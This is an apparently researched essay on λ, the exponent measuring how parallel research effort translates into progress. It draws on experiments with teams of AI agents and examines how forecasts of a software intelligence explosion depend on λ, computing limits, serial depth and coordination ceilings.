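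The division of roles also matters, because sharing findings can lead all agents to the same approach, and assigned roles counteract that. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AReaL-RSI*, had agents write faster code for graphics processors. In seven comparisons, code from agents that shared findings and had specialised roles ran in 1.9 to 27.5 per cent less time than code from agents exploring alone, and in 1.3 to 33.9 per cent less time than code from agents that shared findings without specialising.

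A few other studies vary the number of agents but measure something that doesn't convert into λ. In *AI-Supervisor* (2026), one agent found an average of 6.2 gaps in existing research per task and seven agents found 3.9, which would imply a negative λ. But the system kept only the gaps that agents agreed on, so the additional agents also checked results. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications each processed the least text in groups of about eight, but text processed per agent doesn't measure output. In *ENPIRE* (2026), where every agent had its own robot, adding agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable way of doing a physical task. Comparing those times would give a λ for agents and robots together.

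### The proposed NanoGPT tests

Trammell argues that existing tools limit how much research can usefully go on at once, and he has proposed an experiment to measure this. Researchers would give groups of AI agents of increasing size a well-defined research problem for a fixed period and record each group's progress. His example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes over 77 records.

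No published experiment appears to have done this in full. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, wrote in April that there was no public evidence of agents working at scale on this kind of task. The language-model task that Tan and her co-authors used is closely related to the speedrun, but they compared only two team sizes, one agent and four, and held total spending fixed. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes agents that formed three teams for the same sort of task and found seven improvements of quite different kinds. That suggests agents can avoid crowding into one topic, but estimating λ would require running the same system at several sizes.

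Other experiments have varied the amount of work without varying the number of agents. In July 2026 METR (2026) reported six expensive runs on the speedrun itself, starting from the 78th record. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but once spending reached about $3,000, if not sooner, human labour would have been better value. This may be partly because an agent can find only certain types of improvement. If it can find ten improvements and the first run finds eight, a second run can add at most two, so running the agent twice doesn't double the gain.

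A second run that finds little is not necessarily evidence of stepping on toes. If it starts after the first has finished and still finds little, the agent has used up the improvements within its reach, and the loss should be attributed to β. λ is below 1 only if two simultaneous runs do worse than two in succession. An experiment that raises the budget of a single agent can't separate the two effects.

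In *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) describes a test on a version of the speedrun that allows changes only to the optimizer, the method that adjusts a model's weights during training. Two agents worked on it for days and did about 10,000 training runs. The human record was 2,990 training steps. An agent based on Claude cut this to 2,930 and one based on OpenAI's Codex cut it to 2,950, although the Codex agent processed 7.5 times as much text. Both mostly combined methods from existing papers. The amount of text processed would be a poor measure of L here, and so would hours, because the Claude agent was idle for a third of the time.

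Luck could also distort the results of Trammell's experiment, because training times vary a little from run to run and a larger group has more chances of a lucky one. Suppose 100 agents each submit a useless change and random variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent. The best submission will look about 1.3 per cent faster than the original, compared with about 0.8 per cent for ten agents. These figures would imply a λ of 0.2 even though no agent had made any progress. METR saw this problem in its own runs, where GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress that disappeared when METR timed their final versions again.

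In the academic paper behind his article, Trammell suggests a second test that needs no new agents. Researchers could examine the speedrun's past improvements to see whether many contestants could have found them in parallel. This would have been possible if the improvements work independently of one another, but if some are useful only in combination with earlier ones, contestants probably had to find them in sequence.

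The first ten records, listed in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), show both patterns. The third record introduced a new optimizer called Muon, the fourth improved it, and the sixth spread the extra computation it needed across several processors. The last two changes couldn't have been made before Muon existed, and in percentage terms they account for about 15 per cent of the progress from 45 minutes to 7.8. The seventh record, by contrast, came from upgrading a standard software library, and that upgrade probably didn't depend on any of the other changes.

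METR's classification of the full history suggests that much of the work could have been done in parallel. Techniques taken directly from existing papers and software account for a 6.7-fold speed-up out of the total 31-fold, which is more than half of the progress on a logarithmic scale, and contestants could have tried many of them at once. But because these techniques were already known, the early speedrun is better evidence of how quickly people can apply known ideas than of how quickly they can discover new ones.

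*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that a set of improvements together made language models 7.9 times as computationally efficient, whereas multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7. This gap could mean that the improvements overlap or that they reinforce each other, depending on how the separate effects were measured. Suppose two changes each double efficiency on their own and together multiply it by eight. Removing either one from the finished model then cuts efficiency by a factor of four, and multiplying those two effects gives 16, twice the true total. A combined effect below the product is therefore a sign of reinforcement if researchers measure each change by removing it from a modern model, but a sign of overlap if they measure it by adding it to the old model. Researchers carrying out Trammell's second test would need to measure the records both ways.

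Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, make a broader case for experiments, arguing that economists can't learn much more about returns to AI research from existing statistics. Counts of published papers miss work borrowed from other fields, and the usual equation comes from economies in which research grew by a few per cent a year, so it may not hold for a sudden thousandfold increase. They suggest, among other things, giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. They concede that experiments may also rest on a wrong model, and that only a few organisations can afford to test whether an improvement still works at the scale of the largest AI systems.

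### Evidence from AI companies

Companies already use far more agents than any of these experiments did. In September 2026 Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one of its internal platforms. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. These findings don't determine λ, though together they may seem to imply that it is very low.

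The number of agents is a poor measure of how much research effort rose. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 1,000 human researchers. If each of 30,000 agents does 1 per cent as much research as a person, total effort rises by a factor of 1.3, and progress would fall well short of doubling even with a λ of 1. If each agent does as much as a person, effort rises by a factor of 31, and a less than twofold increase in progress would mean a λ below about 0.2. Some agents may also be testing software or answering routine questions, and others may be waiting for computing power.

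Measures of output are also hard to interpret. METR notes that Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code its staff added with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that staff estimated their own productivity gain at around fourfold. But more code doesn't necessarily mean better research, and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. Attributing faster progress to AI would also require subtracting the contributions of human researchers and of growth in the computing power used for training, and the results are visible only after a new model is finished.

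Changes in difficulty can also hide part of the effect. If agents tripled a company's research effort, λ were 1, and the problems became 60 per cent harder over the same period, progress would speed up by a factor of about 1.9. The company's pace would not have doubled, even though none of its agents had duplicated any work.

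## What AI forecasting models assume about λ

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research, and they use versions of the idea production function to estimate how fast AI would then improve. Their main concern is a software intelligence explosion, in which better AI does more research, the research produces better AI, and progress keeps accelerating without additional computing hardware. The value of λ matters because research labour would rise so much at once. After a 900-fold increase, progress would be 15 times as fast with a λ of 1 as with a λ of 0.6.

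### Thirty copies, each thinking thirty times as fast

A 900-fold increase is the starting point of Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a forecast by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They suppose that an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's computing power stays constant from then on. Without the constants that set the scale, their equations are:

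dS/dt = R^λ S^(1−β)

R = L^α C^(1−α)

S is the level of AI software, L is research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. R combines L and C into a single research input, with weight α on labour. Dividing the first equation by S gives the usual idea production function, with R as the measure of effort. Because AI systems now do the research, L rises in proportion to S.

Their median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β. To estimate the immediate jump in the rate of progress, they use a slightly different version in which λ applies only to the number of copies. Having 30 times as many copies multiplies the rate by 30^(λα), which is 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast adds no parallel workers, so its exponent is just α, and it multiplies the rate by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The two effects together make progress about 15 times as fast.

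The table repeats the calculation for other values of λ. The last column applies λ to speed as well as to copies.

| λ | Effect of 30 times as many copies | Effect of 30 times the speed | Combined effect | Combined effect if λ also applies to speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 15 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 30 | 30 |

Exempting speed from λ therefore makes a large difference when λ is low, because progress would be 5.5 times as fast even if the extra copies contributed nothing.

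The main equations have no such exemption, because λ applies to the whole research input. Putting a 900-fold increase in labour into them gives 7.7, about half the other answer. The two calculations agree if labour is measured in copies. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when it improves by an amount worth as much as doubling the number of copies, and they convert gains in speed and ability into extra copies. With their median values, thinking twice as fast is worth as much as having 3.2 times as many copies. On that conversion, 30 copies at 30 times human speed are worth about 8,700 copies at human speed, and 8,700^0.3 is again about 15.

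### Where the 0.6 comes from

Davidson and Houlden explain λ with the saying that nine women can't make a baby in a month. In a footnote, they say they aren't aware of good evidence about λ's value and refer readers to the online version of a model Davidson published in 2023. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this online version, which lets visitors change the model's parameters, including an "R&D parallelization penalty" that plays much the same role as λ.

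The value of 0.6 is a judgement that lies between the average of about 0.2 in published regressions and the values above 0.9 that counts of duplicated discoveries imply. Neither kind of evidence supports 0.6 in particular. The closest match may be the estimates for computer vision by Besiroglu and colleagues, which give a λ of about 0.4 and an α of about 0.65 in Davidson and Houlden's notation. The exponent on labour alone, λα, is then about 0.25, close to Davidson and Houlden's 0.3, though this estimate leaves out duplication between teams.

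A published exponent on researchers alone, with equipment held fixed, already corresponds to λα, so a forecaster who multiplied it by α again would count the shortage of equipment twice.

The value of α matters at least as much as λ, and it is also an assumption. Davidson and Houlden set it at 0.5 by assuming that labour accounts for half of software progress, but some of the evidence they cite suggests a higher value. For *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, forecasters asked AI researchers how much more slowly they would work with a tenth of the computing power, and the answer was 40 per cent. If a researcher's output is proportional to computing per researcher raised to the power 1 − α, this implies an α of about 0.78. With that α and λ still at 0.6, the 30 faster copies would speed up progress by a factor of 69 instead of 15.

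That is a long extrapolation, because an answer about a tenfold cut may not hold when 900 times as much labour shares the same computers. The *AI 2027* forecasters added further assumptions and arrived at 21.

Davidson and Houlden treat their 15-fold result as one estimate among several. Five AI researchers gave direct estimates of the overall speed-up, which correspond to a tenfold speed-up in software. Their separate estimates for each source of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied a 28-fold speed-up. The *AI 2027* forecasters' own breakdown gave a factor of 5 for a system that may be similarly capable, and 417 for a more capable one. Davidson and Houlden chose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They set the median below most of the estimates partly because earlier, weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

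The forecast's starting point therefore depends only weakly on the 0.6. But researchers who estimate the whole speed-up are also implicitly estimating λ, because they have to guess how much 30 copies would get in each other's way.

When Davidson and Houlden posted *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter worried that readers would take the formal presentation as a sign that evidence constrains the results. This worry is reasonable for λ. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers, and they give λα a wide range, from 0.15 to 0.6. With α at 0.5, λ would be between 0.3 and 1.2, so they don't rule out that complementarity outweighs duplication.

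### What λ decides and what r decides

After the first jump, progress may accelerate or slow down. Better software amounts to more research labour, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. Davidson and Houlden write p for λα, so doubling labour with fixed computing multiplies the rate of progress by 2^p. Their measure of the returns to research, r, is p/β, because only labour can grow in their scenario. Combining the equations makes the rate of progress proportional to S^(p − β), which leads to a simple rule:

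next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling of software takes less time than the one before, while if r is below 1, each takes longer. The value of p affects only how quickly the doubling times change. With an r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the last if p is 0.3, and about 7 per cent less if p is 0.6.

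The table shows the cumulative effect. It uses Davidson and Houlden's assumption that software now doubles every three months and their median first jump of 8, so the first doubling takes 11 days. For simplicity, r stays constant.

| r | p | Months to 10 doublings | Months to 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.15 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 4.6 | 11.8 |
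| 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 19.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 9.5 | 66.0 |

A higher p speeds up progress when r is 1.2 but slows it down when r is 0.7. For a given r, a higher p means a higher β, so progress responds more strongly to extra labour but also gets harder more quickly. With an r of 0.7, the second effect is larger, so less duplication would make the slowdown after the first jump sharper.

Davidson and Houlden describe p as less important than their other parameters, and the table supports this when r is close to 1 and the first jump is fixed. But λ can also change the first jump, which accounts for most of its effect when r is 1.2 and the jump is taken from their simple calculation. Ten doublings then take 3.0 months if λ is 0.3, 1.7 months if it is 0.6 and 0.8 months if it is 1.

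### Estimating r without knowing λ

Forecasters can estimate r from the growth rates of software and research effort, even though steady growth conceals λ. Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate by Erdil and colleagues that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They then make a series of adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
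|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer exploit new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns will probably worsen before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The first adjustment is mostly a change of units. Davidson and Houlden measure software in equivalent copies, and they estimate that doubling training efficiency counts as about two doublings of the number of copies.

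The adjustments for hardware depend on α. If software, researchers and computing have all grown steadily, the equations imply that the growth rate of software divided by that of researchers equals r × (1 + k(1 − α)/α), where k is the growth rate of computing for experiments relative to that of researchers. λ doesn't appear separately in this formula, which simplifies to r × (1 + k) when α is 0.5. Davidson and Houlden's two deductions for hardware lower r from 4 to 1.7. The formula would give the same reduction if useful computing had grown about 1.4 times as fast as the number of researchers.

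If it had grown three times as fast, r would fall from 4 to 1, and the last adjustment, which cuts r by about 30 per cent, would leave 0.7. Progress would then slow after the first jump. Davidson and Houlden give a reason to use a smaller deduction. The most important experiments may be those close to the size of the largest training runs, and companies can't run many more of these than before, because the largest runs have grown along with the computing available. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends heavily on how much of past progress came from computing, even if nobody settles the value of λ.

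Davidson and Houlden draw p and r separately in their simulations because their best evidence is about r. For a given r, a higher p therefore implies a higher β. With r at 1.2, β is 0.125 when p is 0.15 and 0.5 when p is 0.6. This is sensible when the evidence is only about a ratio. But they also set the size of the first jump separately, so a simulation can combine a λ high enough for rapid acceleration with a first jump that implies a low λ. If λ determined both the acceleration and the first jump, the fastest scenarios would probably be even faster.

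They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches a limit. They place that limit 6 to 16 years of progress away, measured at recent rates. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the doublings to the limit, and progress then begins to slow. Overall, they estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that software alone would deliver more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about 20 per cent that it would deliver more than ten.

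### A forecast that leaves out duplication

In an earlier Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth examine only whether progress would accelerate. They illustrate the answer with a simplified model in which AI researchers write papers and every paper brings software closer to its next doubling. One AI system writes a paper a month and two systems write two, so λ is 1.

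In one example of an explosion, the first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers, and each later doubling takes 50 per cent more papers than the one before. The first doubling lasts two months. The company can then run two systems on the same hardware, and they write the next three papers in 1.5 months. If this continued, the doubling times would add up to eight months, after which the model predicts infinite progress.

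If duplication lowers λ to 0.6, two systems produce only 1.52 papers' worth of distinct results a month, so the second doubling takes 1.98 months, barely less than the first. The model now takes 16 years to reach infinity instead of eight months. If λ is 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last and there is no explosion.

In this example, λ does determine whether progress accelerates, because β, the rate at which doublings get harder, is held fixed. Lowering λ therefore lowers r, from 1.71 to 1.03 and then to 0.85. A forecaster who measures r directly has already included the effect of duplication, but one who estimates β separately also needs λ.

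Eth and Davidson's chart of progress over the first year also ignores duplication. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, they calculate that later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a total improvement of about 30-fold in a bit under a year. With a p of 0.3, the later doublings would take 33, 36, 39 and 43 days, and software would improve more than 100-fold in the same time. Leaving out duplication greatly exaggerates the slowdown at that value of r. It also exaggerates how quickly progress speeds up in an explosion. With an r of 3, the fifth doubling takes 4.8 days in their calculation but would take 17 days if p were 0.3.

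Eth and Davidson are much less optimistic about parallel labour in their guess about the first jump. They expect AI systems to supply orders of magnitude more research labour than people do, but suggest that the doubling time might fall only from about six months to one or two. They don't specify λ, but if labour rose a thousandfold, a speed-up of three to six times would correspond to a p between 0.16 and 0.26, slightly below Davidson and Houlden's median.

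### The parallelization penalty in Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's 2023 model covers a longer period, including the years in which AI gradually takes over research and other work. It also allows for better computing hardware and more company spending on it. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argues that the model understates how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delays the point at which AI can automate all work, from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who tried other settings found delays of two or three years.

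A delay of five years is surprisingly short for such a large change in λ. A hundredfold rise in effort multiplies progress by 25 when λ is 0.7 but by only 1.6 when λ is 0.1. The delay is probably short partly because the model's forecast depends heavily on computing power. The model assumes that the algorithms of 2020 would be good enough for human-level AI with enough computing power. λ has less influence on a forecast like this than on a forecast of what follows a sudden surge of AI researchers.

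The critique gives two reasons to expect unusually heavy duplication in AI. Many governments and companies attempt the same things because they are competing for a technology with large military and commercial value, and the excitement attracts investors who can't tell good projects from bad. The commenter replied that secretive rivals and uninformed investors are common in other fields too. Wasted effort also doesn't make λ low by itself, as the simplest models of patent races show. Justifying a λ of 0.1 would require evidence that the wasted share rises steeply with the number of researchers.

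The commenter also objected that the model applies the λ penalty even when no parallel workers have been added, such as when AI automates coding and every researcher works twice as fast as a result. Davidson and Houlden's later calculation avoids this by not applying the penalty to increases in speed.

| Forecast | Exponent | What it applies to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | 0.7 | Output of hardware and software research | Best-guess setting on the model's website |
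| *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* | 0.1, as an alternative | The same | Research on machine learning, and general arguments about duplicated effort |
| Eth and Davidson | 1, implicitly | Number of AI researchers | Simplification |
| Davidson and Houlden, first jump | λ = 0.6, with α = 0.5 | Number of copies, but not their speed | Judgement; they know of no good evidence |
| Davidson and Houlden, later progress | p from 0.15 to 0.6, median 0.3 | Research labour, measured in copies | The same judgement, with a wide range |

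### When computing power is the limit

Even when λ is 1, progress can speed up by less than the increase in AI researchers. In Davidson and Houlden's calculation, 900 times as much labour makes progress only 30 times as fast, because the amount of computing stays the same.

Even this may be too optimistic, because their formula for R implies that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing. It sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 1. Davidson and Houlden call this an important assumption. The table shows how much labour alone could raise the research input at lower elasticities, if λ is 1 and labour and computing start with equal weights.

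| Elasticity of substitution | Labour doubles | Labour rises 30-fold | Labour rises 900-fold | Labour rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 5.5 | 30 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The three cases are almost indistinguishable after a doubling of labour, but differ by a factor of 15 after a 900-fold increase. It would therefore be hard to tell which case applies using data from a period when research labour grew gradually, and a forecaster who fitted a constant exponent to those data could greatly overestimate the effect of a surge in labour.

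Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of computing power. The researchers could choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them, stop a run as soon as its result was clear, and test ideas on small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better tools for an existing model, need little computing power.

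Better software would also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If software improvements multiplied the number of useful experiments as fast as they multiplied the number of AI researchers, labour and computing would in effect grow together, and α would no longer affect whether progress accelerates. With Davidson and Houlden's medians for λ and β, each doubling would then take about 22 per cent less time than the last, instead of 3 per cent less. This depends on small experiments being useful. More efficient software doesn't allow more experiments at the largest scale if a company keeps using all of its computers for a single training run.

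Training a new model takes time as well as computing power, and the longest runs last several months. More researchers can't shorten a run that has already started, but they can design the next one to need less computing. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company could use a 30-fold improvement in efficiency to cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing. They conclude that training time would delay an explosion but not necessarily prevent it.

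### When people still have to do some of the work

Davidson and Houlden define their AI systems as able to replace every human researcher, and assume that nobody pauses the work to understand it, check its safety or assess legal risks. If people still had to do part of the research, that part could slow the rest. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on a field's progress depends mainly on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

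Suppose a research project takes a person 100 hours, and AI can do 90 hours of that work 900 times as fast. People must still do the other ten hours. The project now takes 10.1 hours, so the same researchers can finish 9.9 times as many projects. Making the AI faster or running more copies cannot raise this above ten. If people had to do only one hour, the limit would be 100.

No one duplicates anyone else's work in this example, and doubling both the people and the AI systems would double the number of projects. But an economist who saw research labour rise 900-fold and output rise 9.9-fold would calculate an exponent of about 0.34. Once AI learned to do the remaining ten hours of work, progress would speed up sharply. Someone who had treated 0.34 as a constant λ would not expect this.

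Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They call the tasks that hold back production weak links. In their model, even unlimited output of some tasks yields only finite production if people have to do the others. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, almost none of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) between 1950 and 2023 would have happened, even though machines for the tasks already automated kept improving.

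Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Growth speeds up for at least 75 years and reaches 5 per cent a year or more in every scenario. The acceleration is slow at first, with output only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than under constant growth, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. The path over the first 75 years is much the same whether machines eventually take over every task or people always keep a few. They warn that these figures are very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry's work had been automated.

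Jones and Tonetti's results don't directly contradict Davidson and Houlden's. AI software could improve very quickly while economic output grew slowly, because the economy also depends on work such as farming and construction. The two forecasts disagree more about research itself. Jones and Tonetti assume that automation spreads through research gradually, so people remain a weak link for some time, while Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when human researchers are no longer needed.

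## Many copies or faster thinking: limits to parallel research

If λ is constant and above zero, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Suppose 100 engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in a year. With λ = 0.6, the idea production function implies that about 7.4 billion engineers could do it in ten minutes. Trammell uses a factory like this to argue that the extrapolation must fail. Engineers have to identify possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds, and with today's tools no number of people could do all that in ten minutes.

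*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extrapolates from a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 to estimate what would happen if AI multiplied effective research effort by five every year for a decade. Effort would rise almost ten-million-fold and total factor productivity about 50-fold, an advance that would otherwise take more than 300 years.

### A ceiling on useful effort

In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), the paper behind his article, Trammell adds another input to research, which he calls parallelization technology. It consists of the tools and methods that let people or AI systems divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Effective research input is then whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the amount of effort that parallelization technology can absorb. If P stands for that amount, a simple way to add the rule to the idea production function is:

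(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) [min(L, P)]^λ

While L is below P, the equation works as before. Once L exceeds P, extra researchers add nothing and the local λ is zero.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and just enough tools to keep them all productive. AI then raises research effort a thousandfold, to the equivalent of a million researchers, while better tools raise the number they can support to 10,000. Effective effort rises only tenfold. With a λ of 0.6, progress becomes four times as fast, whereas it would have become 63 times as fast if the tools had set no limit. Another thousandfold increase in effort would have no effect unless that limit rose too, but an economist who compared total effort with progress would calculate a λ of 0.2 and might expect the pace to quadruple again.

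The result depends heavily on how much room there was below the ceiling initially. Trammell thinks there was usually some room, because a shortage of researchers has generally held back technology more than a shortage of ways to use them. The table repeats the example with different starting points.

| Ceiling before the surge, relative to effort | Rise in effective effort | Rate of progress afterwards, relative to before |
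|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 4 |
| 5 | 50-fold | 10 |
| 20 | 200-fold | 24 |
| 100 or more | 1,000-fold | 63 |

Historical data can't show which row applies, because the ceiling has no effect on progress as long as L stays below P. Even a perfect regression would fail to detect it.

A sudden cut-off is a simplification. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests in a note that a growing population of AI researchers might take on the most parallelizable tasks first, so each further task would be harder to divide. λ would then decline gradually as L rose.

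*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar ceiling from the tasks that AI can't yet do. If H is human labour, X is AI labour, m is the share of research tasks that AI can perform and σ (below 1) is how easily one task can substitute for another, research capacity R satisfies:

R ≤ min(H + X, H/(1 − m)^(1/(1 − σ)))

If σ is 0.5 and AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, capacity cannot exceed 100 times what the people would achieve alone. At 99 per cent, the limit is 10,000 times. More efficient AI allows more copies, which raises only X and does not change the limit, whereas more capable AI raises the limit by raising m.

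### Three outcomes for self-improving AI

The ceiling matters most when AI systems do all the research on AI software, because better software then means more researchers. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort, the ceiling makes no difference. If it improves more slowly than effort but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it keep rising.

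Suppose L in the equation above rises in proportion to A, and P in proportion to A^s. When the ceiling binds, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λs − β), so growth accelerates only if s is greater than β/λ, which is 1/r. The table uses a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, so r is 1.2. L and P start equal, and the first doubling of technology takes one month.

| s | Rise in the ceiling when technology doubles | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months to 20 doublings |
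|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.93 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 87% | 0.97 | 16 |
| 0.83 | 78% | 1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 1.15 | 101 |

With an s of 1, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 15 months. With an s of 0.9, they would take 37 months. At 0.83 growth is exponential, and at 0.5 it slows down.

So an r above 1 is no longer enough to produce an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out. Nobody has measured s, and how much this weakens the usual forecasts depends on how far r is above 1. If r is 1.2, the ceiling has to rise by more than 78 per cent with every doubling of technology, whereas if r is 3, a rise of 26 per cent is enough.

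A company with far more AI researchers than it can use would presumably assign some of them to find ways to use more researchers at once. Trammell replies that this is a research problem like any other, and that only so many researchers can usefully work on it at the same time.

### Experiments that have to wait for earlier ones

Some of the limit on parallel research comes from what Trammell calls serial depth. A training run is a long chain of computations, each dependent on the result of the one before, and researchers often need the outcome of one run to design the next. More chips let a company run more chains side by side, but only faster chips or other new technology will reduce the time a given chain takes.

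A company also can't avoid the wait by trying everything at once. Trammell imagines an AI model with ten trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each of which can only be 0 or 1. Storing every possible version would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. So researchers have to use earlier results to decide what to try.

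Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the cost of such waiting. If a fraction S of a job has to happen in sequence and N workers can share the rest equally, they finish the job faster than one worker by a factor of:

1/(S + (1 − S)/N)

*Amdahl's law for AI agents* applies the formula to AI systems that have to wait for a person to make a decision, but they could equally be waiting for an experiment. If 10 per cent of the work is serial, the speed-up is never more than tenfold.

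| Workers (N) | Speed-up when S is 0.1 | Local λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0 |

In the table, λ falls almost to zero although no two workers ever do the same thing.

The law limits how quickly a group can finish one project, not how many projects it can do. If a field has 1,000 independent projects, 1,000 researchers can take one each, and λ is 1. The serial fraction limits the whole field only when later projects need the results of earlier ones. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which considers when a crash programme could build an AI with general human abilities, makes the same distinction. Money can speed up a programme that has several approaches to try at once, but it helps much less when problems must be solved in a fixed order or experiments need lengthy training in the physical world.

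In mathematical proof, AI systems can find out in advance which steps depend on which. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), agents wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and worked in parallel on parts that didn't depend on one another. For one theorem about finite groups, they finished sooner than agents following a sequential schedule, but parallel work didn't reduce the amount of text they had to process. The agents working in parallel also had to wait for Lean repeatedly, because it took several minutes to check some files and more than half an hour to rebuild the whole collection.

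Better technology can turn serial work into parallel work. Older language models, known as recurrent networks, had to process each training passage one word at a time. The transformer, the design behind most current models, can process all the words in a passage at the same time, so developers can use many more chips at once. Trammell gives the hypothetical example of an accurate simulator for the robot factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once instead of taking turns on the real production line.

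### Keeping many researchers out of each other's way

Trammell also attributes the ceiling to coordination. A million AI researchers have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, spread out across the promising directions and combine their work at the end.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports a small experiment in which three AI workers at a time tried to rebuild a library for reading XML, a common file format. A coordinating agent proposed three different tasks, but in one version the software withheld its instructions from the workers. All three then wrote code for the same missing feature, and none of them improved the starting score. Similar overlaps occurred in both repeat runs. When the workers received assignments, they could build on earlier improvements. Both versions used the same models and budget, so the difference came from the assignments, a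 simple form of parallelization technology.

A single coordinator can easily direct three workers, but with a million it would have to read so many results that it would become a serial step. A hierarchy of coordinators would pass on only summaries. Another problem is that one error can cascade through everything an agent does afterwards, as Kim and colleagues note.

### Fewer copies, each thinking faster

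Faster thinking can shorten a chain of reasoning that extra copies can't divide. Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days, with 60 spent on thinking and programming that others could share, 30 on thinking that has to happen in sequence, and 10 on waiting for experiments. The table compares three AI teams that each supply 900 times as much labour as one person.

| Team | Days to finish | Speed-up |
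|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 40.1 | 2.5 |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | 10.1 | 9.9 |

A single number for research effort can't distinguish these teams. The 15-fold speed-up in Forethought's forecast reflects this difference because the forecast applies λ to the number of copies but not to their speed.

Davidson used this point in 2023 to answer a critic who thought his model should assume much heavier duplication. If extra workers add little, he argued, a company gains a great deal by running fewer copies faster. Suppose AI replaces 1,000 human researchers and does the same total amount of work. If it runs as 1,000 copies at human speed, the pace of progress stays the same. If it runs as ten copies at 100 times human speed, and nothing else limits progress, the pace rises by a factor of 100^(1 − λ), which is about 6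 if λ is 0.6 and about 40 if λ is 0.2. A lower λ therefore makes the arrival of such AI more disruptive, because it means human research was losing more by being spread over many people.

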